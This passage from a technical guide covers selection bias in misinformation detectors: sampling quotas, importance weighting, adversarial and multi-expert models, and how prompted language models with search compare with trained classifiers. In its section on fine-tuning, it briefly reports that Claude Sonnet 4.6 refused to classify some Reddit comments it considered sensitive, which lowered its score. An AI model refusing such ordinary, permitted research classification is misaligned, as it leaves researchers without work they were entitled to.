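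These intervals assume that posts are independent, but posts from the same account rarely are. A common approximation for the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of posts, m is the number per account and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on two posts from the same account. If 12 people wrote the 240 true Austrian posts, 20 each, and ρ is 0.2, the effective sample size is only 50. The Austrian interval would widen to about 8–27%, and the difference from Germany would no longer be clear. The team therefore needs posts from more Austrian accounts, not just more posts from the same ones.

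Some accounts will not reveal a country or political community. The team should report them as a separate group, since guessing where they belong could hide the differences it wants to measure. It should also use group information only to check the detector, not as an input. Xiao and Mayer warn that account classifiers that infer users' credibility from demographic information, such as presumed party or race, risk reinforcing existing biases.

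## Reducing the bias through sampling, weighting and training

When a detector does badly on a new platform, event or publisher, the most reliable remedy is to collect a better sample of posts. Weighting and special training methods can make better use of the posts a team already has, but they cannot supply information that those posts lack.

### Collecting a better sample

A quota fixes how many posts the team collects from each platform and period, so the source that is easiest to search can't fill the dataset. For the German-language detector, the team might collect 500 posts from each of X, Telegram and TikTok every quarter for a year, or 6,000 in all. With a limit of ten posts per event, each of these 12 groups would cover at least 50 events. The same limit would reduce the number of posts about Paul Walker's death in Twitter15 from 80 to ten. The team can also limit the number of posts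 per publisher and account. Within each quota, it should choose posts at random, because choosing the most popular ones would bring back one of the filters described earlier.

The team should remove near-duplicates before splitting the data. Verhoeven and colleagues found about 1.5 million duplicates among the 6.7 million articles they had relabelled for misinfo-general, or roughly 22%. On social media, a post that repeats a rumour word for word after "This is false:" is nearly identical to the rumour but has the opposite label, so a person should check any group of near-duplicates whose labels differ. The team should also record how many copies it removed, because if the target population counts every post, a rumour that 300 people copied matters more than one that a single person posted.

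The true posts should come from the same sources as the false ones. Wu and Hooi recommend this, along with expert labels for individual posts. A team can run one search per event, limited to one platform and one week, and label every post it returns. It then doesn't need to add true examples from newspapers.

*MDFEND* (Nan, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduced Weibo21, a Chinese dataset that comes fairly close to this. Its 4,488 fake items are posts that Weibo's own moderators had judged false. Its 4,640 real items date from the same period and had passed through NewsVerify, a service that looks for and checks suspicious posts on Weibo. Both classes therefore contain posts that somebody had reason to check.

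The labels are still uneven across subjects. About 76% of the items on disasters are fake, compared with 27% of those on finance. Always guessing the more common label for an item's subject would be right 62% of the time, although the dataset as a whole is almost evenly balanced. Quotas for each combination of subject and label would remove this shortcut.

PerFact, a newer collection of Persian posts from X, has a more extreme case. Its military posts consist of 153 rumours and 14 non-rumours (Sheikhqoraei, Heshmati and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks*). Their detector was 90.1% accurate on this subject, but labelling every military post a rumour would be about 92% accurate.

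### More publishers or more articles

Verhoeven and colleagues tested how much the variety of publishers matters when the number of articles is already large. They used their publisher split, which tests a detector on the least prolific publishers. They kept the test set unchanged but cut the training set to the one, two or three most prolific publishers in each Media Bias/Fact Check class. Each training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles.

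With one publisher per class, the gap in MCC between familiar and unseen publishers was about 0.5 instead of 0.10. The gap narrowed as the researchers added a second and third publisher to each class, and the results became more consistent from year to year.

The score on familiar publishers was 0.48 in the full experiment, so a gap of 0.5 almost certainly means that this score rose while the score on unseen publishers fell. A team that tested only on a random split would have preferred the narrower dataset. The experiment may somewhat exaggerate the benefit of variety, because the remaining publishers were the largest and the test publishers were the smallest. Choosing the remaining publishers at random would separate the effect of their number from that of their size. Even so, a team with money for 10,000 more articles should probably spend it on articles from publishers it does not yet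 have.

### Importance weighting

If a team cannot collect more posts, it can make the under-sampled ones count for more. The necessary weights follow from the formula for selection bias in the first section:

P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1)

Suppose that a post's chance of entering the dataset depends on its content x but not on its label y once x is known. Then P(S = 1 | x, y) equals P(S = 1 | x), and rearranging gives

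P(x, y) = w(x) · P(x, y | S = 1), where w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)

Multiplying each post's loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction) by w(x) therefore makes the average over the dataset equal, in expectation, to the average over the target population. This works only if selection does not depend on the label once x is known and every kind of content in the target population has some chance of being included.

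In the simplest case, x is the platform. Suppose the target population has 50,000 posts on platform A and 50,000 on platform B, and the dataset has 900 from A and 100 from B.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inclusion, P(S = 1 \| x) | 900 / 50,000 = 0.018 | 100 / 50,000 = 0.002 |
| Average chance, P(S = 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weight of each post | 0.56 | 5 |
| Total weight | 500 | 500 |

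Each platform now has half of the total weight, but the dataset is still less informative than a balanced one. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of this loss. Here it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or 360 when the weights are not rounded. The weighted dataset is about as useful for estimating an average as 360 posts drawn at random from the target population.

The same weights correct a test score. If a detector is 90% accurate on platform A and 60% on platform B, its unweighted accuracy is 87% and its weighted accuracy is 75%. The weighted figure has a 95% margin of error of about five points, because half of it depends on only 100 posts. With 500 posts from each platform, the margin would be about 2.5 points, so setting a quota for each platform before sampling is better than weighting the results afterwards.

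### Where weighting breaks down

Fact-checkers' choices of which posts to check usually violate the condition about labels. Suppose 90 of the 100 sampled posts from B are false because the sample came from a fact-checker's archive, while only 5% of all posts on B are false. Weighting raises B's share of the training loss from 10% to 50%, which strengthens the misleading link between B and falsehood.

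If the team knows the true share of false posts on B, it can weight by platform and label together. The ten true posts from B would each get a weight of 47.5, and the 90 false ones would each get 0.28. But the effective sample size falls to about 44, and the ten true posts represent nearly half of the target population.

Weighting cannot help with posts that had no chance of entering the dataset. If the dataset has no posts from a platform, calculating that platform's weight would require dividing by zero.

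In real datasets, x usually includes more than the platform, and P(S = 1 | x) is unknown. A common way to estimate the weights is to draw a random sample of unlabelled posts from the target population and train a classifier to distinguish them from an equal number of posts in the dataset. If the classifier gives a post probability p of coming from the random sample, the post's weight is p / (1 − p). The weight is 9 when p is 0.90 and 99 when p is 0.99, so small errors in the classifier can give a few posts most of the influence. Teams often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping brings back some of the bias. If the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, they hardly overlap and weighting is unsuitable.

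Weighting may also do little for a large neural network. Such a model can eventually fit every training post, and once all the losses are close to zero, multiplying them by different weights changes almost nothing. The team should use held-out posts to check whether weighting changed the detector's predictions.

Some methods choose weights without estimating anyone's chance of selection. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (Gong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reweights training items according to how confidently a model classifies them, with an added constraint based on how the news spreads. It reports better detection on news domains (subject areas such as politics or entertainment) that did not appear in training. Such weights are meant to weaken shortcuts. Because they do not make the dataset resemble any particular target population, they cannot replace importance weights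 for estimating accuracy on that population.

### Training a detector to ignore the event

An adversarial method changes what the model learns from each post. The best-known example is the Event Adversarial Neural Network, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *EANN*, designed for posts with text and images. It has three parts:

1. A feature extractor turns the post's text and image into a list of numbers.
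2. A fake news detector uses those numbers to predict whether the post is fake. Its loss, L_d, is high when it predicts badly.
3. An event discriminator uses the same numbers to predict which of the training events the post is about. Its loss, L_e, is high when it cannot tell.

During training, the discriminator's parameters θ_e change so as to lower L_e. The extractor's parameters θ_f change so as to lower L_d and raise L_e at the same time, which pushes the extractor to drop whatever gives the event away. The combined objective is

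L(θ_f, θ_d, θ_e) = L_d(θ_f, θ_d) − λ · L_e(θ_f, θ_e)

The extractor and the detector minimise this quantity, while the discriminator maximises it. λ sets how much hiding the event matters compared with detecting fake posts, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1 without tuning. In code, a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the discriminator implements these opposing goals. It passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the discriminator's correction signal by −λ on the way back to the extractor. The discriminator is needed only during training.

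Suppose that with a feature such as a celebrity's name, L_d is 0.30 and L_e is 0.20, so L_d − L_e is 0.10. Without the name, L_d rises to 0.40 and L_e to 1.20, so the difference falls to −0.80. The extractor will drop the name because doing so lowers the difference, even though the detector then fits its training posts less well.

Wang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no discriminator. The test events were absent from the training data in both datasets.

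| Dataset | Accuracy without discriminator | Accuracy with discriminator | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 64.8% | 71.5% | 0.617 | 0.719 |
| Weibo | 79.5% | 82.7% | 0.800 | 0.829 |

The gain was larger on Twitter, where more than 70% of the tweets were about a single event. Without a random-split score for comparison, the results do not show how much of the loss on new events the discriminator recovered.

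How well adversarial training works depends on how the labels are distributed across events. If a dataset has two events, one with only true posts and one with only false posts, predicting the label is the same task as predicting the event, so the two parts of the training objective directly conflict. Twitter15 is close to this case because nearly all posts about an event share its label. Adversarial training makes more sense when every event has both true and false posts, which researchers have to arrange when they collect the data.

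Forcing all events to look alike can also do harm when they differ greatly, a problem known as negative transfer. *MetaDetector* uses weighted adversarial training to limit this, and reports better results than earlier methods on Twitter and Weibo data, especially when events differ strongly.

### Separate experts for separate subjects

MDFEND takes nearly the opposite approach and tells the model which domain an item belongs to. BERT first converts the words into vectors. Several small networks called experts then each produce their own representation of the item. A "domain gate" receives a learned vector for the domain together with a summary of the text, and gives each expert a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The final representation is the weighted sum

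v = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_T r_T

where r_i is the output of expert i and a_i its weight. A classifier labels the item from v. An item about health can thus draw mainly on experts that proved useful for health, while a domain with few items can borrow from the others.

On Weibo21, MDFEND reached an F1 of 0.914, compared with 0.898 for a text-only version of EANN and 0.880 for a BERT model trained on all domains together. EANN also beat a plain network with the same structure, which scored 0.869. All nine domains appeared in both the training and test sets, so Nan and colleagues showed that MDFEND shares data well between known domains but did not test it on a new one, for which its gate would have no learned vector. Part of MDFEND's advantage may also come from the uneven labels described above, since the gate receives the domain directly.

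For a harder test on PerFact, Sheikhqoraei and colleagues removed all 449 posts about the murder of Babak Khorramdin from the training data and used them as the test set. Their model, MDRD, extends MDFEND with larger experts and data on reposts and accounts.

| Detector | F1, ordinary split | F1, unseen event | Accuracy, ordinary split | Accuracy, unseen event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND | 78.1 | 64.1 | 78.2% | 69.6% |
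| MDRD | 79.9 | 66.8 | 80.0% | 69.6% |

Both detectors lost 13 or 14 points of F1, and their accuracies on the new event were nearly the same. The test was also easier than it looks, because the murder belonged to the "society" domain and the gate had been trained on other posts from that domain. A single event cannot show how typical the loss is. The detectors also only separated rumours from non-rumours, and PerFact's rumours include those that turned out to be true.

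### Training on several tasks

Multi-task training adds variety by using other datasets. *On Unifying Misinformation Detection* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a model called UnifiedM2 on four tasks: finding political bias in sentences, fake news in articles, false rumours in tweets and clickbait in headlines. The tasks share one language model, RoBERTa, and each has its own small classifier on top. Training minimises the sum of the four losses, with items from the smaller datasets repeated so that each task has a similar number of examples. The idea is that a feature specific to one dataset will not help with the other three.

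To test the model on new events, the researchers first trained it without any rumour data. They then fine-tuned it on eight of PHEME's nine events and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for every event.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without the other tasks | 47.1% | 33.9 |
| Earlier model from 2019 | 48.3% | 41.8 |
| Earlier model from 2020 | 39.6% | 46.6 |
| UnifiedM2 | 64.7% | 44.7 |

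UnifiedM2 beats plain RoBERTa by almost 18 points of accuracy and 11 of macro F1, but the 2020 model still has a higher macro F1 than UnifiedM2. Because one label dominates most events in PHEME, UnifiedM2's lead in accuracy is less reliable than the 2020 model's lead in macro F1.

Training on more tasks did not always improve performance. In the main experiment, which was not designed to keep events separate, RoBERTa trained on rumours alone had an F1 of 86.9. Adding clickbait raised this to 87.8, while adding fake news articles lowered it to 78.7. Lee and colleagues suggest that long articles are too different from tweets. Yet the model trained on all four tasks scored 92.5, compared with 90.5 without the articles. Such results are hard to predict, so a team has to try the combinations.

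The shared training also helped when a few labels were available for a new task. With 50 labelled examples, UnifiedM2's macro F1 averaged 70.3 over five new tasks, compared with 65.2 for models trained on one of the original tasks. For false claims in Covid-19 tweets, the figures were 59.7 and 54.0. With ten examples, the average advantage was less than two points.

### Publisher Style Aggregation

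Wu and Hooi proposed a remedy of their own for the event-separated test on which eight detectors had done so badly. Publisher Style Aggregation (PSA) imitates a reader who opens an account's profile before deciding whether to believe it:

1. A simple network encodes the post, alone or averaged with its comments.
2. The method gathers the other available posts by the same account and combines their word vectors.
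3. A second network extracts a "style" vector from the combination.
4. The model adds this vector to the encoding of the post and predicts the label.

With PSA, accuracy on unseen events was 19.0 points higher than that of the best earlier detector on Twitter15, 20.6 points higher on Twitter16 and 2.9 points higher on PHEME. About a third of the gain on Twitter15 came from using a simpler network that averaged the post with its comments, rather than from publisher information. The best earlier detector scored 42.8% on that dataset, the simple network without publisher information 48.7%, and the same network with PSA 61.8%.

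Much of the rest may come from a new shortcut. Wu and Hooi show that most publishers in Twitter15 posted under only one label, and treat this as evidence that an account's credibility is stable. It could equally result from the collection method. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine several collections, so an account's label partly reflects the collection it came from. Separating the training and test data by event can leave the same publishers in both, so a model can recognise an account from the training set and repeat its label. The small gain on PHEME fits this explanation, because PHEME comes from one source and its labels belong to individual posts.

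In a cross-dataset test, PSA raised accuracy from 46.6% to 64.0% when the model was trained on Twitter15 and tested on Twitter16, and from 48.0% to 60.8% in the other direction. The researchers removed events that the two datasets shared, but the test is still inconclusive because they do not report removing shared publishers, and both datasets drew on some of the same collections.

A better test would keep both the events and the publishers in the test set out of training, then compare the result with performance on familiar publishers posting about the same events. If PSA's advantage disappeared for new publishers, it would have replaced one shortcut with another. It could still be useful on a platform where the same accounts post for years, because an account's record is reasonable evidence there. But a new account has little record to use, and relying on past records could lead the detector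 to pass the first false post from a usually reliable source.

### Recent comparisons on the same unseen data

Each of these methods performs well in the paper that introduced it, so comparisons on common test data are more informative. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, tested seven detectors designed for several domains. They used political news, entertainment news and items about Covid-19. They trained each detector on two of these domains and tested it on the third, and for comparison repeated the tests with training data from all three. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the three test domains.

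| Detector | Main idea | Domain seen in training | Domain unseen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAUD | Language-model summaries and user profiles | 96.5 | 76.2 | 20.3 |
| MMHT | Content and user behaviour | 95.4 | 73.8 | 21.6 |
| EDD | Shared and domain-specific features | 93.0 | 67.8 | 25.2 |
| M3FEND | Multi-domain model | 92.0 | 65.6 | 26.5 |
| UPDATE | Patterns of user engagement | 90.0 | 60.9 | 29.1 |
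| REAL-FND | Adaptation by reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 71.7 | 8.0 |
| EANN | Adversarial training | 68.6 | 57.2 | 11.4 |

All seven detectors lost ranking accuracy, five of them by more than 20 points. Their order also changed. REAL-FND was sixth of seven on familiar domains but third on unseen ones, ahead of three detectors that had beaten it by at least ten points. A team that chose its method from results on familiar domains would probably have rejected REAL-FND.

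EANN came last in both columns. Since it was already weak on familiar domains, its low scores may be due more to its old text and image components than to adversarial training. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

DAUD, the researchers' own detector, did best, but its AUC was only 76 on unseen domains, compared with 97 on familiar ones. It relies on users who engaged with news in more than one domain, so many of the people sharing news on the unseen subject were not new to it. Yang and colleagues leave the case without such users to future work. The Covid-19 items come from MM-COVID, which failed the keyword check described earlier, so some of the scores may reflect shortcuts in the data.

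The researchers also left ordinary single-domain detectors such as BERT out of the test on the unseen domain, arguing that they cannot transfer knowledge between domains. But a team could train BERT on two domains and test it on the third. Without that result, the table shows how the remedies compare with each other, but not whether any of them is better than no remedy.

*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) also holds out one dataset at a time. It reports that its own detector, DelSA, did best on two of the three unseen datasets, while another, DRES, was slightly ahead on the third. Because the best detector can vary with the data, a team should compare detectors on data close to its own target population.

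A test of a remedy should compare it with a plain model trained on the same posts. If the remedy removes posts, as a limit on posts per event does, the plain model should also be trained on a random selection of the same size. *Truth over Tricks* uses a similar control to separate the effect of shortcuts from the effect of a smaller training set.

### Choosing settings without using the test set

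Every remedy above adds choices, such as the limit per event, the cap on weights, the value of λ, the number of experts and when to stop training. If a team makes these choices using scores on the "unseen" test set, the set is no longer unseen, even if none of its posts entered the training data.

The effect can be large when the test set is small. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on 150 posts, and each version has a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score is four points. If the errors were independent, the best version would score about 67% by luck, and that seven-point gain is larger than the one EANN got from its discriminator on Twitter. The real inflation is usually smaller because similar versions make similar mistakes.

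Readers cannot always tell from a paper whether this has happened. Wang and colleagues describe a validation set, a separate set used to choose settings, for their Weibo data. For Twitter they mention only a training set and a test set, yet they stopped training early and do not explain which posts they used to decide when to stop.

Verhoeven and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing all settings on the validation part of their random split and keeping them fixed for the other tests. This keeps the test sets from influencing the settings, but the chosen settings may favour shortcuts, because shortcuts improve scores on a random split. Validation on separate events is better suited to a detector for new events. In their tests of MSuf, Liu and colleagues divided PHEME's nine events into three for training, three for validation and three for testing.

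Nine events are hardly enough for this. By Kochkina and colleagues' counts, 59% of the rumours in those validation events are true, compared with 2% in the test events, so a threshold that suits the first group may fail on the second. A team with only a few events can rotate them, choosing settings on one group and testing on another until each event has been in the test set once. It should choose the settings again in each round, using only the events outside that round's test set.

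A team may use unlabelled posts from the target platform to estimate weights if it will also have such posts when the detector is in use. It will have none about stories that have not happened yet, so a test of performance on new stories should withhold unlabelled posts about those stories.

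## Whether language models and evidence search avoid the problem

Quotas, weights and adversarial training start from a labelled dataset and try to reduce the bias from how its posts were selected. A developer can instead ask a general language model whether a post is true, with or without giving it search results. This uses no labelled posts, except perhaps a few examples in the prompt.

### The case for prompting

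A classifier trained on TruthSeeker2023 can learn to flag every tweet that names Biden, because that rule lowers its training loss. A prompted language model is not trained on those labels, so it does not learn the rule from them. Its training text also covers far more publishers, subjects and periods than any misinformation dataset. Search can add facts from after the model was trained. For a post like "the bridge is closed", it can also find evidence about the bridge, which the post's wording cannot provide.

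Some results fit this argument. In the FakeSV video test described earlier, GPT-4 and GPT-4o lost less accuracy on unseen events than most of the trained detectors. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, with no examples in the prompt, reached a weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of 0.885 on Reddit posts about cancer.

Search can greatly improve a model's accuracy on recent facts. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cut-off reported for any model they tested. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% of open questions about such facts correctly from memory and 93.5% with its own web search, not counting questions it declined. But these facts, such as a company's chief executive or a footballer's club,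 are easy to look up, while a new rumour often has no official page that confirms or refutes it.

### Claims from late 2025

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with 901 English claims that fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December 2025. Six models searched the web for text and images, then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

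The researchers also checked whether the claims were really new to the models. They had each model write a fact-check from memory and compared its evidence with that in the professional article. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely on all three similarity measures for 17% to 29% of the claims. Many new claims depend on old facts, such as the claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. His birth year and the minimum age for senators show that he would be ineligible.

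The table gives scores for these familiar claims, for the rest, and for 154 claims that were unfamiliar to all six models on every measure.

| Model | Familiar claims | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, rest | Macro F1, 154 claims | Accuracy, 154 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 57.7 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 56.4 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 23% | 61.1 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 59% |
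| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20% | 61.2 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 54.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29% | 57.5 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 62% |

All six models did better on familiar claims, but the difference in accuracy was statistically significant for only four. Always answering "refuted" would be correct for 68% of the 154 claims, which is more than any of the models got right, though its macro F1 would be only 27. The macro F1 scores are imprecise because only 19 of the 154 claims are supported.

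The 154 claims, 17% of the original set, are themselves a selected sample and may include an unusual number of obscure ones. If a fifth of the new claims on a platform can be checked from old knowledge, a detector used there will benefit, so a test of its overall performance should keep such claims. Removing them makes sense when the aim is to measure how well a model finds and uses evidence.

The gap between these scores and Luna's 93.5% probably comes more from differences in the questions than in the models, but Luna is also newer than all six models. Nobody seems to have tested late-2026 models on a large set of fact-checked claims from after their training, so it is unclear how much of the gap they have closed.

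### Memory and hindsight

Pretraining contamination, in which a model's training text already contained the test items or their answers, is likely for older benchmarks. AVeriTeC, a widely used set of real claims with web evidence, draws on fact-checks that mostly concern events of 2020 or earlier.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* tested the effect of replacing people's names, place names and dates in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims with placeholders. Without search, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-14B fell only from 71% to 68%, but the share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy changed little because 68% of the claims are false and the model rejected even more of them after the replacement.

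Removing names also makes a claim harder to check, which could explain the drop without any memorisation. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017. Without the names, it recognised 69% of true claims, up from 39%, so missing information alone does not make every model more likely to label true claims "false". GPT-2-XL is a weak control, since it did worse than always answering "false" even with the names included. A second recent model, phi-4, showed the same drop as Qwen.

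Search can also leak answers by returning evidence published after a claim. Giving Qwen3-14B access to such evidence raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC by 6.3 points. Part of that gain came from claims for which the researchers could find no earlier evidence. Where earlier evidence existed, the gain was 3.1 points. Accuracy hardly rose on a second dataset, QuanTemp++, because only about 4% of its evidence was newer than the claim. *LiveFact* addresses this problem by supplying evidence in time slices, so a team can test a detector with the evidence available at a given moment.

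It can be difficult to choose test claims from after a model's training cut-off. In a test on financial facts, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance for facts from after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the cut-off its developer states. The model's responses still indicated knowledge of such facts up to early 2023. A model's own reports of its knowledge are therefore a poor basis for choosing test claims. It is safer to leave a gap of some months after the stated date and check whether the model can answer without search.

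### GPT-4 on older datasets

Thibault and colleagues ran a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 24 claims datasets, once from memory and once with web search. The average F1 was 65.0 without search and 64.6 with it. The averages conceal large differences in both directions:

| Dataset | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| IFND | 42.0 | 56.5 |
| Snopes Fact-news | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| LIAR-New | 63.6 | 69.7 |
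| TruthSeeker2023 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Twitter16 | 55.8 | 49.2 |
| Twitter15 | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| Rumors | 80.7 | 69.5 |
| PubHealthTab | 49.3 | 30.8 |

The results for Twitter15 and Twitter16 support the case for prompting, even though GPT-4 scored far lower than the random forest that saw only tweet IDs. GPT-4 had not trained on the link between dates and labels, so its lower score may be a better measure of its ability to detect misinformation. GPT-4's high scores are harder to interpret, because Thibault and colleagues acknowledge that much of the test data could be in its training text. A search that returns the fact-checker's own article would also raise the score without showing that the model can weigh evidence.

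They argue that fixed labels can also mislead. For the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place", GPT-4 answered roughly that Vietnam is not just a place but a country, and the scoring counted this as an error. PolitiFact had rated another claim false because it came with a fake video, but the dataset's text did not mention the video and was true by itself.

Two annotators checked whether the model's reasoning was valid. Among 100 LIAR-New answers that disagreed with the label, they judged the reasoning valid in 55 and invalid in 30, and could not settle the rest. They judged 38 valid and 34 invalid out of 100 for FEVER, and 39 valid and 3 invalid out of 70 for MM-COVID. They found almost no invalid reasoning where the answer matched the label. If a detector disagrees with 30% of LIAR-New's labels, its real error rate might therefore be between 9% and 14%.

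This makes comparisons with trained detectors unfair, since a trained detector can learn a dataset's labelling habits and score higher by reproducing them. But it does not excuse every disagreement. A well-argued verdict on a caption is little help to a moderator deciding whether to flag a post with a fake video. Many of the disputed claims were too vague to check, and better test items would help more than more lenient scoring.

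### Comparisons with trained models

Verhoeven and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.25 on misinfo-general, while their fine-tuned detector scored 0.46 on familiar data and 0.33 on articles from other years. Llama-3-8B is a small model from April 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The dataset also labels articles by publisher, which makes it a poor test of how well a model judges individual articles.

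*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also found that fine-tuning worked better, but on a different task. The study classified 900 Reddit comments on three false or misleading claims by whether they expressed belief in the claim, corrected it, or did neither. The labels do not record whether a comment is true. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on such comments, had a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42 with the same general labels, partly because it refused to classify some comments it treated as sensitive.

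The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. With only three claims, RoBERTa must have trained on comments about the same claims it was tested on. An event-separated split would remove that advantage, and training on two claims and testing on the third would show how much of RoBERTa's lead remains. The researchers had also used ChatGPT to find candidate comments for each label before a person confirmed them, so the sample may contain too many clear examples. The study is better evidence that results are sensitive to prompt wording. For one model and claim, replacing general labels with ones written for the claim raised macro F1 from 0.31 to 0.54.

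Some methods combine a general model with a small labelled dataset. Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of its answer:

1. They append "True" to a claim, then "False", and record the activations in each case.
2. They average the difference over many claims, which gives a direction in the space of activations.
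3. They project the activations for each plain claim onto this direction.
4. A small classifier, trained on labelled claims, turns the projection into a verdict.

The method leaves the language model unchanged. Across 11 models with up to 12 billion parameters, it usually beat prompting on LIAR and on FACTors, a collection of claims from 39 fact-checking organisations, but it did not help the larger models on AVeriTeC.

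A direction learned from one dataset transferred unevenly to others. Between LIAR and FACTors, accuracy typically fell by 5–10% of its original value. With directions learned from AVeriTeC, accuracy fell by up to 20% on FACTors, while on LIAR it held steady or improved for some models. Each test used only 100 claims, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, and many of the losses could be chance. Still, the method learns its direction from 200 claims, and its accuracy may depend on where those claims came from.

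### What search finds

A detector that searches for evidence depends on which pages are in the search index, instead of which examples are in a labelled dataset. A claim about a US election may have hundreds of relevant pages, while a rumour in a small language may have only the pages that spread it. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims. Failure rates exceeded 50% in Russian and Chinese and were lower in English. These rates count refusals to answer as failures, and the audit does not separate poor search results from weaknesses in the models.

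Gaps also occur within one language. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots repeatedly over ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A German-language detector could make the same mistake with Austrian or Swiss law.

Even when the right page is in the results, a model may not open it. In more than half of its searches, Luna answered from the short extracts on the results page. Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations identical search results. Across these configurations, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could account for some of that difference. But in a direct test with 50 outdated sports claims, gemma-4-31b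 accepted 14 when it had to find the page itself and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

Audits of chatbots reach different conclusions partly because they use different claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that 35% of answers were false in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that developers had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions over that year, which improved some answers and spread falsehoods in others. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) used only ten claims and found a false-answer rate above 28% in January 2026.

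Results were mixed as of August 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. That month, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation before and after its fact-checks appeared. Tests built around false claims cannot measure how often a model would wrongly flag accurate ones.

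### Prompts, thresholds and test sets

A prompted detector usually still needs a threshold, and the data used to set it can be as narrow as any training set. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score how misleading PolitiFact claims were. With a threshold of 0.742, chosen on the same claims, the model caught 91% of the false or mostly false ones and wrongly flagged 34% of the others. GPT-5.4 mini needed a threshold of 0.86, so teams should set the threshold again whenever they change models.

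About 91% of those claims were false or mostly false, which gives GPT-5.4 a precision of 96%. On a feed where 2% of posts are false, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%. PolitiFact tends to check statements that sound doubtful, so ordinary true posts should be easier to recognize as true. Precision on a real feed could therefore well be higher than 5%, but measuring it would require a test on ordinary posts.

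Performance also depends on the kind of falsehood tested. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had three older models rate the credibility of genuine news and of false claims from fact-checkers' archives, and found a gap of 2.1 to 2.4 points between the two. Two of the models also rated newly generated falsehoods, and the gap between these and genuine news was 1.5 to 1.8 points narrower. The generated items also differed in format and source, so they were not necessarily more deceptive, but a detector chosen for its performance on archived claims could do worse on them.

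Prompt writers also choose what information about the account to include. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) showed seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, the same PolitiFact claims attributed to different invented users. None of the models was more suspicious of users in lower-status jobs, but all seven became more suspicious when the profile listed two earlier posts rated false. That may be reasonable, but fact-checkers' choices determine who has such a record, so including it can bring their selection back into a detector that was never trained on their labels. A team can measure the effect by running the detector on the same posts with and without the account's record.

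## Estimating performance from a random sample of current posts

Tests on held-out events, publishers or platforms can show that a detector relies on a shortcut, but they still use posts from filtered datasets. To measure how well a detector works on the posts it will screen, a team has to draw a random sample of those posts, label them, and compare the labels with the detector's output. This test is as necessary for a prompted language model as for a trained classifier.

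### Drawing and labelling the sample

The team starts with the sampling frame, the list from which it will draw posts. For the German-language detector, the frame might be every public German post that appeared on X, TikTok and a list of known Telegram channels during four weeks of 2027. A platform can draw from its own records, while outside researchers depend on the access they can get. If the frame omits part of the target population, such as posts in Telegram channels missing from the list, the results do not cover those posts.

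The team should draw some posts every day so that one news story does not dominate the sample. It should save each post as it stood when the detector would have seen it, because users delete posts, and later replies may debunk them. The team also has to set the detector's threshold before looking at any labels.
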